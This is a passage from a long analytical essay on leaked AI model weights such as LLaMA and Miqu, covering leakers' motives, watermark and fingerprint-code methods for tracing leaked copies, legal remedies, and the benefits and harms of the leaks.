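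UK Biobank has an interest in calling the uploads unintentional, because deliberate ones would mean its vetting let in people who ignore their contracts. But Rocher and Morley, who accuse the charity of playing down the danger, also call them accidental. Since the uploads were mostly accidental, they aren't evidence that enthusiasm or status leads people to leak. They do show that people can break a promise for convenience. The researchers were trying to satisfy a journal, the data was in the same folder as the code, and uploading the whole folder was easier than sorting it. LLaMA's leaker left a private link in the torrent, perhaps for the same reason. One researcher's carelessness can also get others into trouble, as when it led UK Biobank to suspend access for a major US university.

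A separate incident in April 2026 was deliberate. UK Biobank (2026) found three listings on a Chinese shopping site that appeared to offer its data for sale. In two of them, according to the research leaders at the hospitals involved, someone outside the approved project had used an approved colleague's account. One of these outsiders was a postgraduate researcher and the other a temporary employee. The charity's investigators said they did not know what motivated the sellers, though asking for money rules out a leak by an enthusiast. If the colleagues had lent their accounts as a favor, the sale began with something that seemed harmless, as forwarding an email might have seemed to an approved LLaMA applicant. The data came from the same pool of trusted scientists as the accidental uploads, so a developer that has vetted its recipients can't assume that every leak will be innocent.

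### How people excuse themselves

Most of these people had agreed to rules and probably thought of themselves as honest. *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), by the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza, offers an explanation of how such people can break rules anyway. It argues that young offenders largely accept ordinary morality but have excuses ready for particular cases. An offender might say that he could not help it, that nobody got hurt, that the victim deserved it, that his accusers were no better, or that he owed it to his friends.

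Nearly all of these excuses are easy to apply to a leaked model. The developer still has its own copy, so a leaker can believe that nobody got hurt, especially if an official release is only days away. One commenter on Phi-4 argued that Microsoft had lost nothing. Meta had turned down many applicants for no apparent reason, so a person could feel that the company deserved the leak. Someone who spends every evening with other hobbyists can feel that he owes them more than he owes a company that emailed him a license. Siponen and Vance (2010) later applied the theory to computer security at work and found that employees who accepted such excuses were more inclined to break security policy.

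Guo and colleagues surveyed employees about breaking policy knowingly but without malice. Employees were more willing to violate a policy if doing so helped them do their jobs, if their coworkers thought it acceptable, and if it fit their self-image. The punishment they expected made no significant difference.

The opinion of colleagues may matter most for model leaks, because an authorized recipient often belongs to two groups with opposite rules. A company that has signed a contract with Mistral expects its staff to keep the model's weights private, but people in a chat room who convert, merge and share models every day see that as selfish. An employee who cares more about the chat room's opinion can break the contract and still feel like a good colleague.

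This research is limited as evidence about leaks because both surveys asked people what they would do, mostly in everyday office situations. Publishing a company's model is far more serious than breaking a rule about passwords, and a real threat of dismissal or a lawsuit might deter people who would risk a reprimand. Excuses are also hard to tell apart from motives. A leaker who believes in open research may have acted on that belief, or may have wanted attention and used the belief to justify the leak afterward.

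### Is "enthusiasm" a convenient label?

Developers have good reasons to attribute a leak to "enthusiasm". The word lets them compliment the model and avoid blaming the customer, as Mistral did. It also keeps attention on one person's excitement and away from their own decision to hand over a file that the person could copy.

Other institutions also choose descriptions that serve their interests. Prosecutors said Teixeira acted out of ego, which denied him the sympathy people give whistleblowers. UK Biobank, which needs volunteers to keep trusting it, called its researchers' uploads unintentional. Each description may be true, but the institution would probably have given it even if it were false.

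The case for enthusiasm, however, rests partly on what the leakers did. Meta never used the word "enthusiasm" about LLaMA, and the evidence for a friendly motive there comes from the leaker's own choices. With Miqu, anyone could see the careful packaging and the jokes before Mensch's statement or independently of it.

This evidence supports a narrower description than Mensch's. The uploader gave the model away, made it easy to use and showed no hostility toward Mistral. The evidence doesn't establish whether the employee acted out of love for the model, for attention or as a favor to a friend. Mistral could have addressed that without naming anyone by saying whether the employee had confessed and what reason he or she gave.

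## Can the person who leaked a model be identified and held to account?

A developer that keeps delivery records, or hides a different mark in each copy of a model, can probably tell whose copy leaked. Identifying the person who shared it takes more evidence, and a lawsuit may not achieve much. Nobody has publicly named the people who leaked LLaMA, Miqu or SDXL 0.9.

### Delivery records

The simplest evidence is a list of who received what. Meta sent each approved applicant a personal link to LLaMA, and the torrent still contained the leaker's link. In the interview he posted as shawwn, Presser guessed that Meta's staff used an internal dashboard to generate each person's link, which would have left such a list.

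Download logs can add detail, because a server normally records the time and internet address of each download. Meta may therefore have been able to see where the leaker was when he or she first downloaded the files. Later entries would be much less useful, because strangers were using the link after Presser publicized it.

The link became evidence only because the leaker left it in the folder. The weights seem to have been the same for every recipient. The leaked files matched Matthew Di Ferrante's official copy, so if he got his through a different link, Meta probably had not marked each recipient's copy.

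Miqu's uploader left no such link. A developer in Mistral's position needs a difference in the weights themselves, and it has to survive the changes that hobbyists routinely make to a model. Raising a single weight from 0.137 to 0.138 in one customer's copy would be enough to identify that copy if nobody altered the file. But a 4-bit conversion with a scale of 0.05 stores both values as the integer 3, which converts back to 0.15, so the two copies would no longer differ.

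### Maker's marks and recipient marks

Most research on marking models is about proving who made them. If a company finds an online service that seems to run its model without permission, it needs to show that the service's model came from its own. Every copy can carry the same mark for this purpose.

Sometimes a developer can recognize its model without having marked it. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares two models by how the overall size of their weights rises and falls from layer to layer. In tests on more than 110 pairs, models with a common ancestor scored higher for similarity than models trained independently by different teams. The test that linked Miqu to Llama 2 also relied on structure that a model inherits from its ancestor.

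*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such inherited features fingerprints and deliberately added ones watermarks, though it notes that researchers often mix up the terms. It cites the Miqu leak as an example of the redistribution these tools should detect. The main difficulty with Miqu, however, was tracing the leak to a customer. Users suspected almost at once that the model was Mistral's, but a mark common to all copies could not have shown which customer's copy had leaked.

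To identify who leaked a model, a developer needs a recipient mark, which differs from copy to copy. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) cites both LLaMA and Miqu to explain why ordinary proof of ownership is not enough, since it shows that someone broke the license but doesn't identify who.

### How developers embed and read a mark

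A mark can be a number written in bits, each a 0 or a 1. Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, hide each bit in the way the model handles one fact it already knows:

1. They choose a fact that the model gets right with high confidence, such as that Paris is the capital of France.
2. Inside the model, the word "Paris" becomes a long list of numbers, which works like an arrow pointing in some direction. They pick two random directions at right angles to each other, one to stand for 0 and the other for 1.
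3. They work out a small change that turns the arrow for "Paris" toward the direction for the bit they want, while the model still answers "France".
4. They alter some of the weights in one or more layers so that the model makes this change by itself.
5. To read the bit later, they run "Paris" through the suspect model and check which of the two directions the arrow is closer to.

A 64-bit mark uses 64 facts. The developer keeps the facts and directions secret, so others don't know where to look for the mark. Someone who retrains the model will usually want it to keep knowing such facts, and the researchers argue that retaining them also preserves the mark. Embedding and reading 64 bits took about five minutes in total.

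Dai and colleagues designed their mark to prove ownership, but a developer could give each recipient a different number, then read the number in a leaked copy and look it up in a table. Ten bits allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, enough for 1,000 recipients if one person leaks an unaltered copy. But nearly every combination would belong to somebody, so a single misread bit would point to an innocent person about 98% of the time. With 64 bits, the chance that a random pattern matches any of 1,000 recipients' numbers is about 1 in 18 quadrillion.

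A mark can also be a statistical pattern in the model's writing. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes one that appears in answers to French prompts. At each point in a text, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into "green" and "red" ones. The researchers trained the model to favor green tokens in French and otherwise behave as before. To find the mark, they asked 1,000 questions in French and counted the green tokens in the answers. If half of all tokens are green by chance, 10,000 tokens should contain about 5,000 green ones, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,300 would be six standard deviations above the average, which happens by chance about once in a billion tries.

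This shows only whether a model carries one particular key. To trace a leak, the developer would have to train every recipient's copy with a different key and then test the leaked model against each key.

Liu, Shin and Wang mark copies of a mixture-of-experts model without training each copy separately. In these models, each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The developer chooses 16 secret phrases. When a prompt begins with one of them, a marked copy sends the prompt's last token to one of four prearranged experts, and the choice of expert gives one digit of the recipient's number. Sixteen digits with four possible values each allow 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, different numbers.

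The developer trains 64 small add-ons once, one for each value of each digit, and merges 16 of them into each recipient's copy. To read the number from a leaked copy, the developer enters each phrase and checks which expert the router picks, or looks for traces of the add-ons in the weights. The researchers numbered up to 10,000 simulated recipients this way and identified every copy correctly. Miqu has no experts or router, so Mistral would have needed another method.

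### When recipients combine their copies

Plain numbering fails if recipients cooperate. Suppose recipients 1 and 2 have the marks 0000000001 and 0000000010. They compare their files and see that they differ wherever the last two bits are stored. They can then build a new copy with a 1 in both places. Its mark is 0000000011, which is 3 in binary, so the developer accuses recipient 3.

*Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) gives a way to number copies that resists attempts to remove the marks by comparing copies. The method relies on recipients finding only the marks that differ between their copies. They don't notice a bit that is the same in all of them, so it stays in the combined copy.

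For each place in the code, the developer secretly picks a probability and uses it to give each recipient a random 0 or 1. When a copy leaks, the developer reads its bits and gives every recipient a score. In the version that Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024), in *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, applied to AI models, the points depend on p, the probability of the value found in the leaked copy:

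points for a match = √((1 − p) ÷ p)

points for a mismatch = −√(p ÷ (1 − p))

If p is 0.1, a recipient with the same value as the leaked copy gains 3 points and everyone else loses a third of a point. An innocent person matches by chance 10% of the time, so their average change in score is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. The people who made the leaked copy match it more often than chance, because its bits came from theirs. Over thousands of places, their scores climb while innocent people's scores stay near zero. The developer accuses anyone whose score is above a set threshold.

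The code has to be long enough to separate the two groups reliably. *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010) gives the length of Tardos's original code as at most:

length in bits = 100 × c² × ln(n ÷ ε)

Here c is the number of people who may combine copies, n is the number of recipients, ln is the natural logarithm and ε is the permitted chance of error. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) confirms that the original constant was 100. For 1,000 recipients, three colluders and a 1% chance of error, the length is 100 × 9 × ln(100,000) = 900 × 11.513, or about 10,362 bits. This is more than a thousand times the 10 bits needed when one person leaks an unaltered copy.

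The 1% is the chance of accusing at least one innocent person among all the recipients. If each innocent recipient had a 1% chance of being accused, the developer could expect to accuse about ten of them. More colluders lengthen the code much faster than more recipients do. Preparing for six colluders instead of three would quadruple the code to about 41,400 bits, while having 10,000 recipients instead of 1,000 would add about 2,100 bits.

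Later research showed that Tardos's code was much longer than necessary. *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* (Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues) showed that a code about five times shorter could reach typical error rates, which would cut the example to roughly 2,100 bits. *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* (2014) reports that improvements to the scheme reduced the constant from 100 to about 4.93, and that the best possible constant is 2. In the example, these constants would give 511 and 207 bits, but both apply to large groups of colluders, so the right figure for three people is probably higher.

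Dai and colleagues embedded at most 1,024 bits, which is too few for Tardos's original code but might be enough for the shortest later versions. Embedding more bits also does more damage to the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores on 15 language tests shifted by an average of 0.022 with 64 bits and 0.058 with 512.

Liu, Shin and Wang use a much shorter code because they assume that colluders average their weights. Averaging leaves a trace of every copy. If two of three colluders have the same value for a digit, its add-on appears in the combined weights at about two-thirds strength, which is more informative than a 0 or 1. With 16 digits and 1,000 recipients, they identified every member of groups of up to eight. With 10,000 recipients, they did so for groups of up to five. These results apply only to averaging, while Tardos proved that his code works whatever the colluders do with the bits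 they can find.

Other researchers have also found colluders hard to guard against. *BlackCATT* (2026) reports that ordinary marks are not enough to trace people who average their copies. In *ZK-Trace* (2026), marks designed for two or three colluders reduced accuracy by between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points in tests on images and satellite-navigation signals. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives each user's mark its own positions and adds random noise everywhere else, so that people who compare copies can't tell which differences belong to the marks.

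This protection may be unnecessary against leaks by enthusiasts. LLaMA and Miqu each seem to have been leaked by a single recipient, and someone who wants to share a model has little reason to look for a partner with a second copy. Collusion is a greater worry when the leaker is a professional thief, or one person who gets several copies by applying under different names.

### How well marks survive

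Even a leaker who isn't trying to hide may alter a mark by compressing the file, and other users then retrain the model and merge it with other models. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that newer marks withstand much of this. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) tested another kind of maker's mark, in which the developer trains the model to memorize 100 ordinary news texts and later checks whether the memorization is still detectable.

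| Test | Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Rounding to 8 bits | At most 0.4% of bits misread |
| Dai and colleagues | Full further training | At most 0.5% of bits misread |
| Dai and colleagues | Merging, with 70% from the marked model | At most 1% of bits misread |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Rounding to 4 bits | Mark found in every trial |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Further training on three datasets | Mark found in every trial |
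| Xu and colleagues | Further training on three datasets | 15% to 98% of the planted texts recognized |
| Xu and colleagues | Merging, with 10% from the marked model | Mark still detectable |
| Liu, Shin and Wang | Rounding the marked weights to 3 bits | Every recipient's number recovered |
| Liu, Shin and Wang | Brief further training | At least 98% of digits read correctly |

Dai and colleagues' figures assume that the developer has the weights. When they could only send questions to the model, they misread up to 4.1% of bits after merging. They merged the marked model with a further-trained version of itself, which is an easier test than merging it with an unrelated model, as hobbyists do.

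Older marks did much worse in the same studies. Many of them train a model to give an odd reply to a secret question, and ordinary changes to the model can remove that behavior. One such method, HashChain, failed completely in all 12 combinations of model and training data that Xu and colleagues tried. Gloaguen and colleagues tested another, which uses about a thousand secret questions, and found the mark in every trial with the weights stored at 8 bits each. At 4 bits, they found it in none of five trials on one model and one of five on another.

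The 3-bit result is the most relevant to Miqu, whose files ranged from about 3.0 to 5.7 bits per weight. It suggests that a mark can survive that much compression, but Mistral has not said how it marked Miqu, and the leak came well before these newer methods. If Mistral gave its customer a quantized copy, it could have added the mark after quantizing it. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes EmMark, a method that does this.

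Inventors of a mark usually test it themselves against attacks they choose, so the results are probably flattering. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) examines marks from an attacker's side and shows that someone who offers a stolen model as an online service can filter out some kinds of secret question, because they look like random text. This is a serious weakness when the developer can only send questions to the model. It matters less for a leak by an enthusiast, since the developer can download the file like everyone else and run it without a filter.

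Access to the file also helped in other tests. When Liu, Shin and Wang removed the least-used quarter of the experts in the marked layers, they could read only 69% to 77% of the digits from the router's choices, but they still read every digit from the weights.

### From a copy to a person

A recipient mark identifies the copy that leaked, but not the person who leaked it. If Mistral gave a customer a marked file and 20 of the customer's employees could open it, reading the mark perfectly would still leave 20 suspects. The leaker could also be an intruder, or a contractor using someone else's password. A download link or user account doesn't prove who used it either, as UK Biobank learned when outsiders used its researchers' accounts.

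Identifying the person takes records that the developer usually doesn't have. The customer may know who copied a 41 GB file in the days before the upload, and the website that hosts the leak may have the uploader's email address and IP addresses. Either record could connect an employee to an account like miqudev, but the customer may prefer not to look, and an uploader can use a false name and someone else's internet connection. Mistral could also mark a separate copy for each employee, if the customer agreed to keep the copies apart.

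Identifying the leaker from a recipient's mark also relies on the developer's honesty. Anyone who holds the secret key can produce a copy with any recipient's mark, so an accused customer could reply that someone at the developer leaked the file. Gloaguen and colleagues note that a dishonest company could similarly put its own maker's mark into a model it doesn't own. They say that proving ownership would normally take further evidence, such as training records, computing logs or electricity bills. To support a recipient mark, the developer could keep a dated record of which file went to whom, ideally one that it couldn't alter later.

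### Do marks deter enthusiasts?

A mark can deter only people who know about it and think that someone will check. A recipient who thinks the risk of being caught is 1% will behave the same whether the true risk is 1% or 99%. It is unclear whether the customer's staff knew about Miqu's watermark before the leak, after which Mensch mentioned it. LLaMA's leaker apparently either forgot that the download link could be traced or didn't care.

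Evidence from other settings suggests that the prospect of being identified and punished may not deter people from leaking. Expected punishment made no significant difference in the workplace survey by Guo, Yuan and colleagues. *War Thunder* players leak under their usual forum names, and warnings did not stop Teixeira. People who share a file for convenience may not consider the risk at all.

Marks may work better as a deterrent for someone who wants praise but also wants to keep their job, since that person has a reason to weigh the risk of being identified. The leaker can compress or retrain the model but cannot check whether the mark is gone, because only the developer can read it. Telling recipients that their copies are marked therefore seems more useful than keeping it secret. The tests of whether marks survive do not show whether they deter leaks, because they measure only whether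 a developer can still read the mark.

### Contracts

The most direct claim against a leaker is breach of contract, since an authorized recipient normally receives the weights under a license or confidentiality agreement. *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights*, published by the Indian legal news site The Leaflet, argues that copyright and trade secret law fit weights so poorly that careful contracts are the last real protection.

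A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. LLaMA's leaker had presumably accepted Meta's terms, but Presser and most of the people who downloaded the torrent had not. With Miqu, the agreement was probably between Mistral and its customer, so the employee who leaked the model was accountable mainly to the customer. Mistral could have sued the customer but had good commercial reasons not to.

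The developer also has to prove its case. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law*, which covers copying a model through its answers, says a company may need to show who acted, through which account, with what intent and with what measurable harm. A link or recipient mark helps identify the account. Harm is harder to show for these leaks. Meta gave LLaMA away to researchers, and SDXL 0.9 leaked days before Stability planned to publish the finished model for free. Mistral could best argue that it had suffered a loss, because it was selling access to its strongest models, but Mensch had called Miqu "an old model".

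Legal scholars also doubt that courts would enforce all the terms developers write. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, 2025) reported that people regularly break such terms, and that developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought money or a court order to enforce them. Gloaguen and colleagues noted in 2025 that no precedent had settled whether model licenses are enforceable.

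Henderson and Lemley think courts have good reasons to reject many of these terms, because they can discourage honest research, limit competition and create something like copyright where none should exist. Their objections are strongest against rules on how the public may use a published model. A promise to keep an unpublished file private is a more ordinary agreement, and a court might well treat it more favorably.

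Two US cases suggest that contracts can work where other claims are weak, though neither involved leaked weights. legallayer explains in *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* that the court in ProCD v. Zeidenberg upheld a license restricting the use of data that copyright alone would not have protected. More recently, OpenEvidence sued over prompts that allegedly drew confidential information out of its AI system. According to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret and copyright claims, but its contract claims survived a motion to dismiss, which allowed the case to continue without deciding who should win.

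### Trade secrets and copyright

A trade secret has to be valuable because it is not generally known, and its owner has to take reasonable steps to protect it. Monash Lens considers closely guarded model weights a clear example. A developer could therefore accuse the leaker of disclosing a secret, because the weights were still private when they were leaked. The leaker might answer that the developer had not protected them well. Meta had offered LLaMA to researchers at many institutions, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed Miqu "quite openly".

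Publication weakens the trade secret claim against everyone except the leaker. Once thousands of strangers have a file, it is hard to call it secret, and someone who downloads it months later may not know that it was leaked in breach of a promise. Someone who copies it in the first few hours, knowing where it came from, has a weaker defense. Trade secret law is therefore most useful against the leaker and the earliest redistributors, who are also the hardest to identify.

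Copyright would apply to redistributors whether or not they had signed anything, but it may not cover weights. It protects what a human author creates, and a training program sets the weights automatically. Henderson and Lemley conclude that both weights and the text a model produces are largely not copyrightable. A developer could argue that its staff made creative choices about the data and training design, but nobody chose the billions of numbers that resulted. Meta nevertheless relied partly on copyright when it asked websites to remove LLaMA.

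Takedown requests usually succeed without a court ruling. Under US law, a website that promptly removes material after a valid copyright notice generally avoids liability for its users' uploads. The user can dispute the notice, and the site may then restore the material unless the complainant sues, but many users don't dispute it. A developer can therefore get a copy removed even if its copyright claim would fail in court, though it can't withdraw a torrent this way.

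US copyright law also lets an owner ask a court clerk for a subpoena that requires a website to identify a user accused of infringement. Mistral could have used one to get whatever details Hugging Face held about miqudev. But miqudev could have fought the subpoena by arguing that weights have no copyright, so Mistral would have risked a ruling to that effect in order to find one employee.

The best-known person to face a public legal complaint over leaked weights is Presser, who redistributed them but was not the leaker. Meta's complaint was a notice to GitHub, not a lawsuit. Kerry Gonzalez's guilty plea over *The Hulk* is a poor guide to what would happen with weights, because copyright undisputedly covers films but may not cover weights.

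## Did these leaks do more harm or more good?

The LLaMA and Miqu leaks probably did somewhat more good than harm. They let thousands of people run strong language models themselves, and no one has publicly tied much serious harm to them. But both the benefit and the harm look small, because developers soon published comparable models that anyone could download. A leak of a much more capable model could turn out very differently.

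### What people gained

Hobbyists had wanted a model like LLaMA for years. Willison (2023) wrote in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that developers had released dozens of open language models, but none was at once easy enough to run at home, large enough to be useful and open enough to tinker with. A model like OpenAI's GPT-3 usually needed several data-center processors costing at least $8,000 each.

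Willison was writing on March 11, a day after the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp. Gerganov's first goal was to run LLaMA on a MacBook at 4 bits per weight, which cut the 7-billion-parameter model to 4 GB and the 13-billion-parameter model to just under 8 GB. Meta had reported that the larger model beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks. Willison ran both LLaMA models on his laptop and said he had expected to wait a few more years for this.

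By March 13, other people had run the smallest LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, at about 10 seconds per token, and on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. A 100-token answer would take about 17 minutes on the Pi and 43 minutes on the phone. That is too slow for a practical chatbot, but the experiments showed how little hardware the model needed.

In the interview he posted as shawwn, Presser predicted that such models would give every child a personal tutor and that the gains would outweigh the harms "by at least 10 to 1". He gave no calculation, and he had just helped spread the model. He also said that the largest public language model until then had 20 billion parameters. He overlooked BLOOM, which a research collaboration had published in 2022 with 176 billion parameters, though few people had the hardware to run it. His stronger argument was that people could run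 the largest LLaMA on one rented processor for about $2 an hour, when a model of that quality usually needed eight.

Researchers benefit from having the weights mainly because they can examine and retrain the model, which a company's API rarely allows. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote enthusiastically in *Open-Source LLMs* that programmers had started modifying LLaMA immediately, that training had become much faster, and that AI research had "dramatically changed".

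### Which projects needed a leaked copy

Meta itself had given many researchers the LLaMA weights, so the leak doesn't deserve credit for everything people built on the model. For example, Stanford built Alpaca, the best-known early derivative, and VentureBeat reported that Stanford was among the institutions Meta had approved.

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA's smallest model, which only continued text, to follow instructions. They started with 175 examples written by people and had an OpenAI model produce 52,000 more, for less than $500. They then trained LLaMA on these for three hours on eight processors, for less than $100. Five of the students compared Alpaca's answers with the OpenAI model's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small and the developers did the judging, but it suggested that a university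 could make a useful assistant very cheaply.

The Stanford team barred commercial use and asked Meta for guidance before releasing Alpaca's weights. But it published the training data and instructions, so anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could reproduce Alpaca for the price of the three-hour training run.

| Project | Source of the weights | Possible without a leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Meta, through approved access | Yes |
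| RedPajama, an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training data | None needed | Yes |
| llama.cpp | Users supplied their own; Gerganov's source is unclear | Yes, but with far fewer users |
| A 4chan guide to running LLaMA at home | The leaked copy | No |
| Miqu's derivatives | The leaked copy | No |

According to Analytics India Magazine, the 4chan guide gave step-by-step setup instructions and explained how to connect LLaMA to KoboldAI, a program for writing with AI. Approved researchers could have managed without the guide. The leak mattered most to people Meta had turned down and people with no institution to apply from.

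### Would Llama 2 exist without the leak?

One of the people defending Miqu on Hugging Face said that Llama 2 would not exist if LLaMA had not leaked. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Meta says it trained Llama 2 between January and July 2023, so it had started before it announced LLaMA. It is more plausible that the leak persuaded Meta to let everyone download Llama 2.

Meta changed its mind about gated releases in 2023. In March, it said it would keep its approach to releasing models. In an April interview with VentureBeat, Joelle Pineau explained LLaMA's gated release. Many people would have liked Meta to go "totally open", she said, but "I don't think that's the responsible thing to do today." But on July 18, Meta opened Llama 2 to developers everywhere, Robison (2023) reported in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*.

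The leak could have contributed to Meta's decision to release Llama 2 openly. It showed Meta how many people wanted the original model, and it made the application process look pointless. But Meta also had commercial reasons for openness. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, said in May that "the platform that will win will be the open one". He also argued that a few Silicon Valley engineers shouldn't control the assistants everyone uses, according to Fast Company Middle East, which calls the decision an "about-face". Amjad Masad, a former Facebook engineer, instead credited Zuckerberg's willingness to take risks, according to *Meta made its Llama 2 AI model open-source because 'Zuck has balls'*.

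Meta also prepared Llama 2 for the public in ways it had not prepared LLaMA. Fortune (2023) reported that outside testers had tried to make the model misbehave and that Meta had written a policy banning uses such as crime and warfare. The public release looks like a planned change of strategy, which the leak may have made easier or brought forward. If it did, the leak is partly responsible for the benefits of a model that people had downloaded 30 million times by late September, and for any harm they did with it.

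### The senators' letter

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, made the best-known case for harm in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg on June 6, 2023. They agreed that open models help outsiders find and fix flaws and could keep a few companies from dominating AI. But they argued that a company can respond to abuse of a model it runs itself, while a leaked model will always be available to criminals. They listed spam, fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations as likely results, and said Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread.

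The senators gave the example of asking for a note that pretends to be from someone's son who needs money. ChatGPT refused, but LLaMA wrote it. The example compared a finished chatbot with a raw model that Meta had not trained to refuse requests. An approved researcher's copy would have written the same note, so the leak changed who could request one.

The senators' two examples of actual trouble were weak. One was that people had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. The other was that Stanford had taken down its public demonstration of Alpaca over false and troubling answers. Taori and colleagues cite hosting costs and inadequate content filters, and say the demonstration had mostly served its purpose. Stanford also had Meta's approval, so this would have happened without the leak. The episode still supports the senators' broader argument about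 control, because nobody could shut down LLaMA the way Stanford shut down a demonstration it hosted.

Several AI researchers and executives criticized the letter in VentureBeat. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, agreed that people could use LLaMA for disinformation or spam, but thought the risk acceptable because the largest closed models were bigger and more capable. He said it was often better to regulate how people use a technology than whether they can get it. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company ran the RedPajama project and who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, said spammers wouldn't use language models because they had much cheaper ways to write messages.

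Prakash had a business interest in open models, but his argument is convincing for bulk spam, where each message earns almost nothing. It is less convincing for the "personalized spam and phishing attempts" that the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish, quoted by Towards AI, had predicted after the leak, because a message written for one victim can earn far more than it costs to produce.

### Misuse on record

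The Decoder saw the LLaMA leak as a test of OpenAI's fears about misuse. There seems to be no public record so far of investigators tracing a spam or fraud campaign to the leaked model. *Runaway LLaMA* describes a Discord chatbot that produced hate speech, but the chatbot's maker said he had downloaded the model legitimately.

The most harmful reported result of any leak that may fit the definition is the fake celebrity pornography that 4chan users made with the leaked first version of Stable Diffusion. Five days later, anyone could have made the same images with the official version. Casper and colleagues report that modified versions of image models with public weights have since become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. That much worse harm is a result of making such models public, but it isn't evidence that the early leaks added much to it.

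The shortage of known cases involving language models is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. Casper and colleagues point out that no company can monitor how people use public weights, and a fraud victim can't usually tell which model wrote a message. But criminals did not need LLaMA. The senators themselves noted that people had already used ChatGPT for malware, phishing and fraud.

### ChatBIT

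The most widely reported misuse of a LLaMA model is ChatBIT, a Chinese system for military intelligence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue collected online. They wanted it to answer questions using open-source intelligence, or information from public sources. Two of the six researchers were from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body.

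On four standard measures, ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher than Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that other developers had made from LLaMA. These measures count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so they reward the expected vocabulary as well as accuracy, and a model trained on military dialogue would naturally do better. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, according to *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report published by Dawn.

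Pineau told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. This is misleading because ChatBIT also kept what LLaMA had learned from its original training. The Stanford team changed LLaMA's behavior considerably with about half as many examples. Still, retraining on that scale mostly teaches a model a style and a subject. It wouldn't have turned an old 13-billion-parameter model, which Fortune (2024) called "far from cutting-edge", into a leading one.

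Accounts differ on which version that was. Dawn and *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (RSIS, 2025) identify it as the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a summary of the same Reuters report, has "Llama 13B", without the 2. So does *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study of AI in Chinese military intelligence. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) calls the base model Llama 2 but describes the model in Meta's February 2023 paper, the original LLaMA.

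The researchers themselves wrote "LLaMA-13B", Meta's name for the first version, so they probably used that one, which Meta never made openly available. Some of them worked at civilian universities that could have applied for access, so they could have received it legitimately. They could also have used a leaked copy or a derivative. Which of these happened is not publicly known.

Even if the weights came from the leak, the project did not depend on it. By the time the paper appeared in June 2024, anyone had been able to download a newer model of the same size, Llama 2, for about 11 months. Meta's terms banned military use of Llama 2, but other Chinese defense researchers used it anyway. Cheung describes engineers at a state aircraft manufacturer who used it to plan radar jamming in simulated air combat, and their system's scores rose by 25% to 31%. Haver judges that the Chinese military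 very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025, which would have made older American models even less important.

### Trust in research access

A leak can also make developers less willing to share their next model with researchers. In May 2023 somebody told CNBC how much data Google had used to train its language model PaLM 2. Lucas Beyer, a Google researcher, complained that such leaks erode trust and lead to "less openness over time", as VentureBeat reported. That leak revealed a fact about a model, not its weights, but a company could easily react to a weight leak in the same way. The senators asked Meta whether it had considered letting researchers use LLaMA only through an API or on Meta's own computers.

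Researchers who follow the rules can also be worse off than people who break them. *Runaway LLaMA* pointed out that bad actors would use the leaked files freely, while the Stanford team was holding back Alpaca's weights until it had talked to Meta.

The feared loss of access did not happen at Meta, which went on to share more. Guzman (2023) observed in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that most of the biggest AI companies were still keeping their models closed, but they had been doing so before the leak. Leaks may still have led some companies to withhold weights from universities, since companies don't usually announce such decisions. These decisions would hurt academics most, the people a gated release is meant to help.

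### How much the leaks changed

To judge a leak, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Roughly:

effect of a leak = (monthly benefit − monthly harm) × months gained + lasting effects

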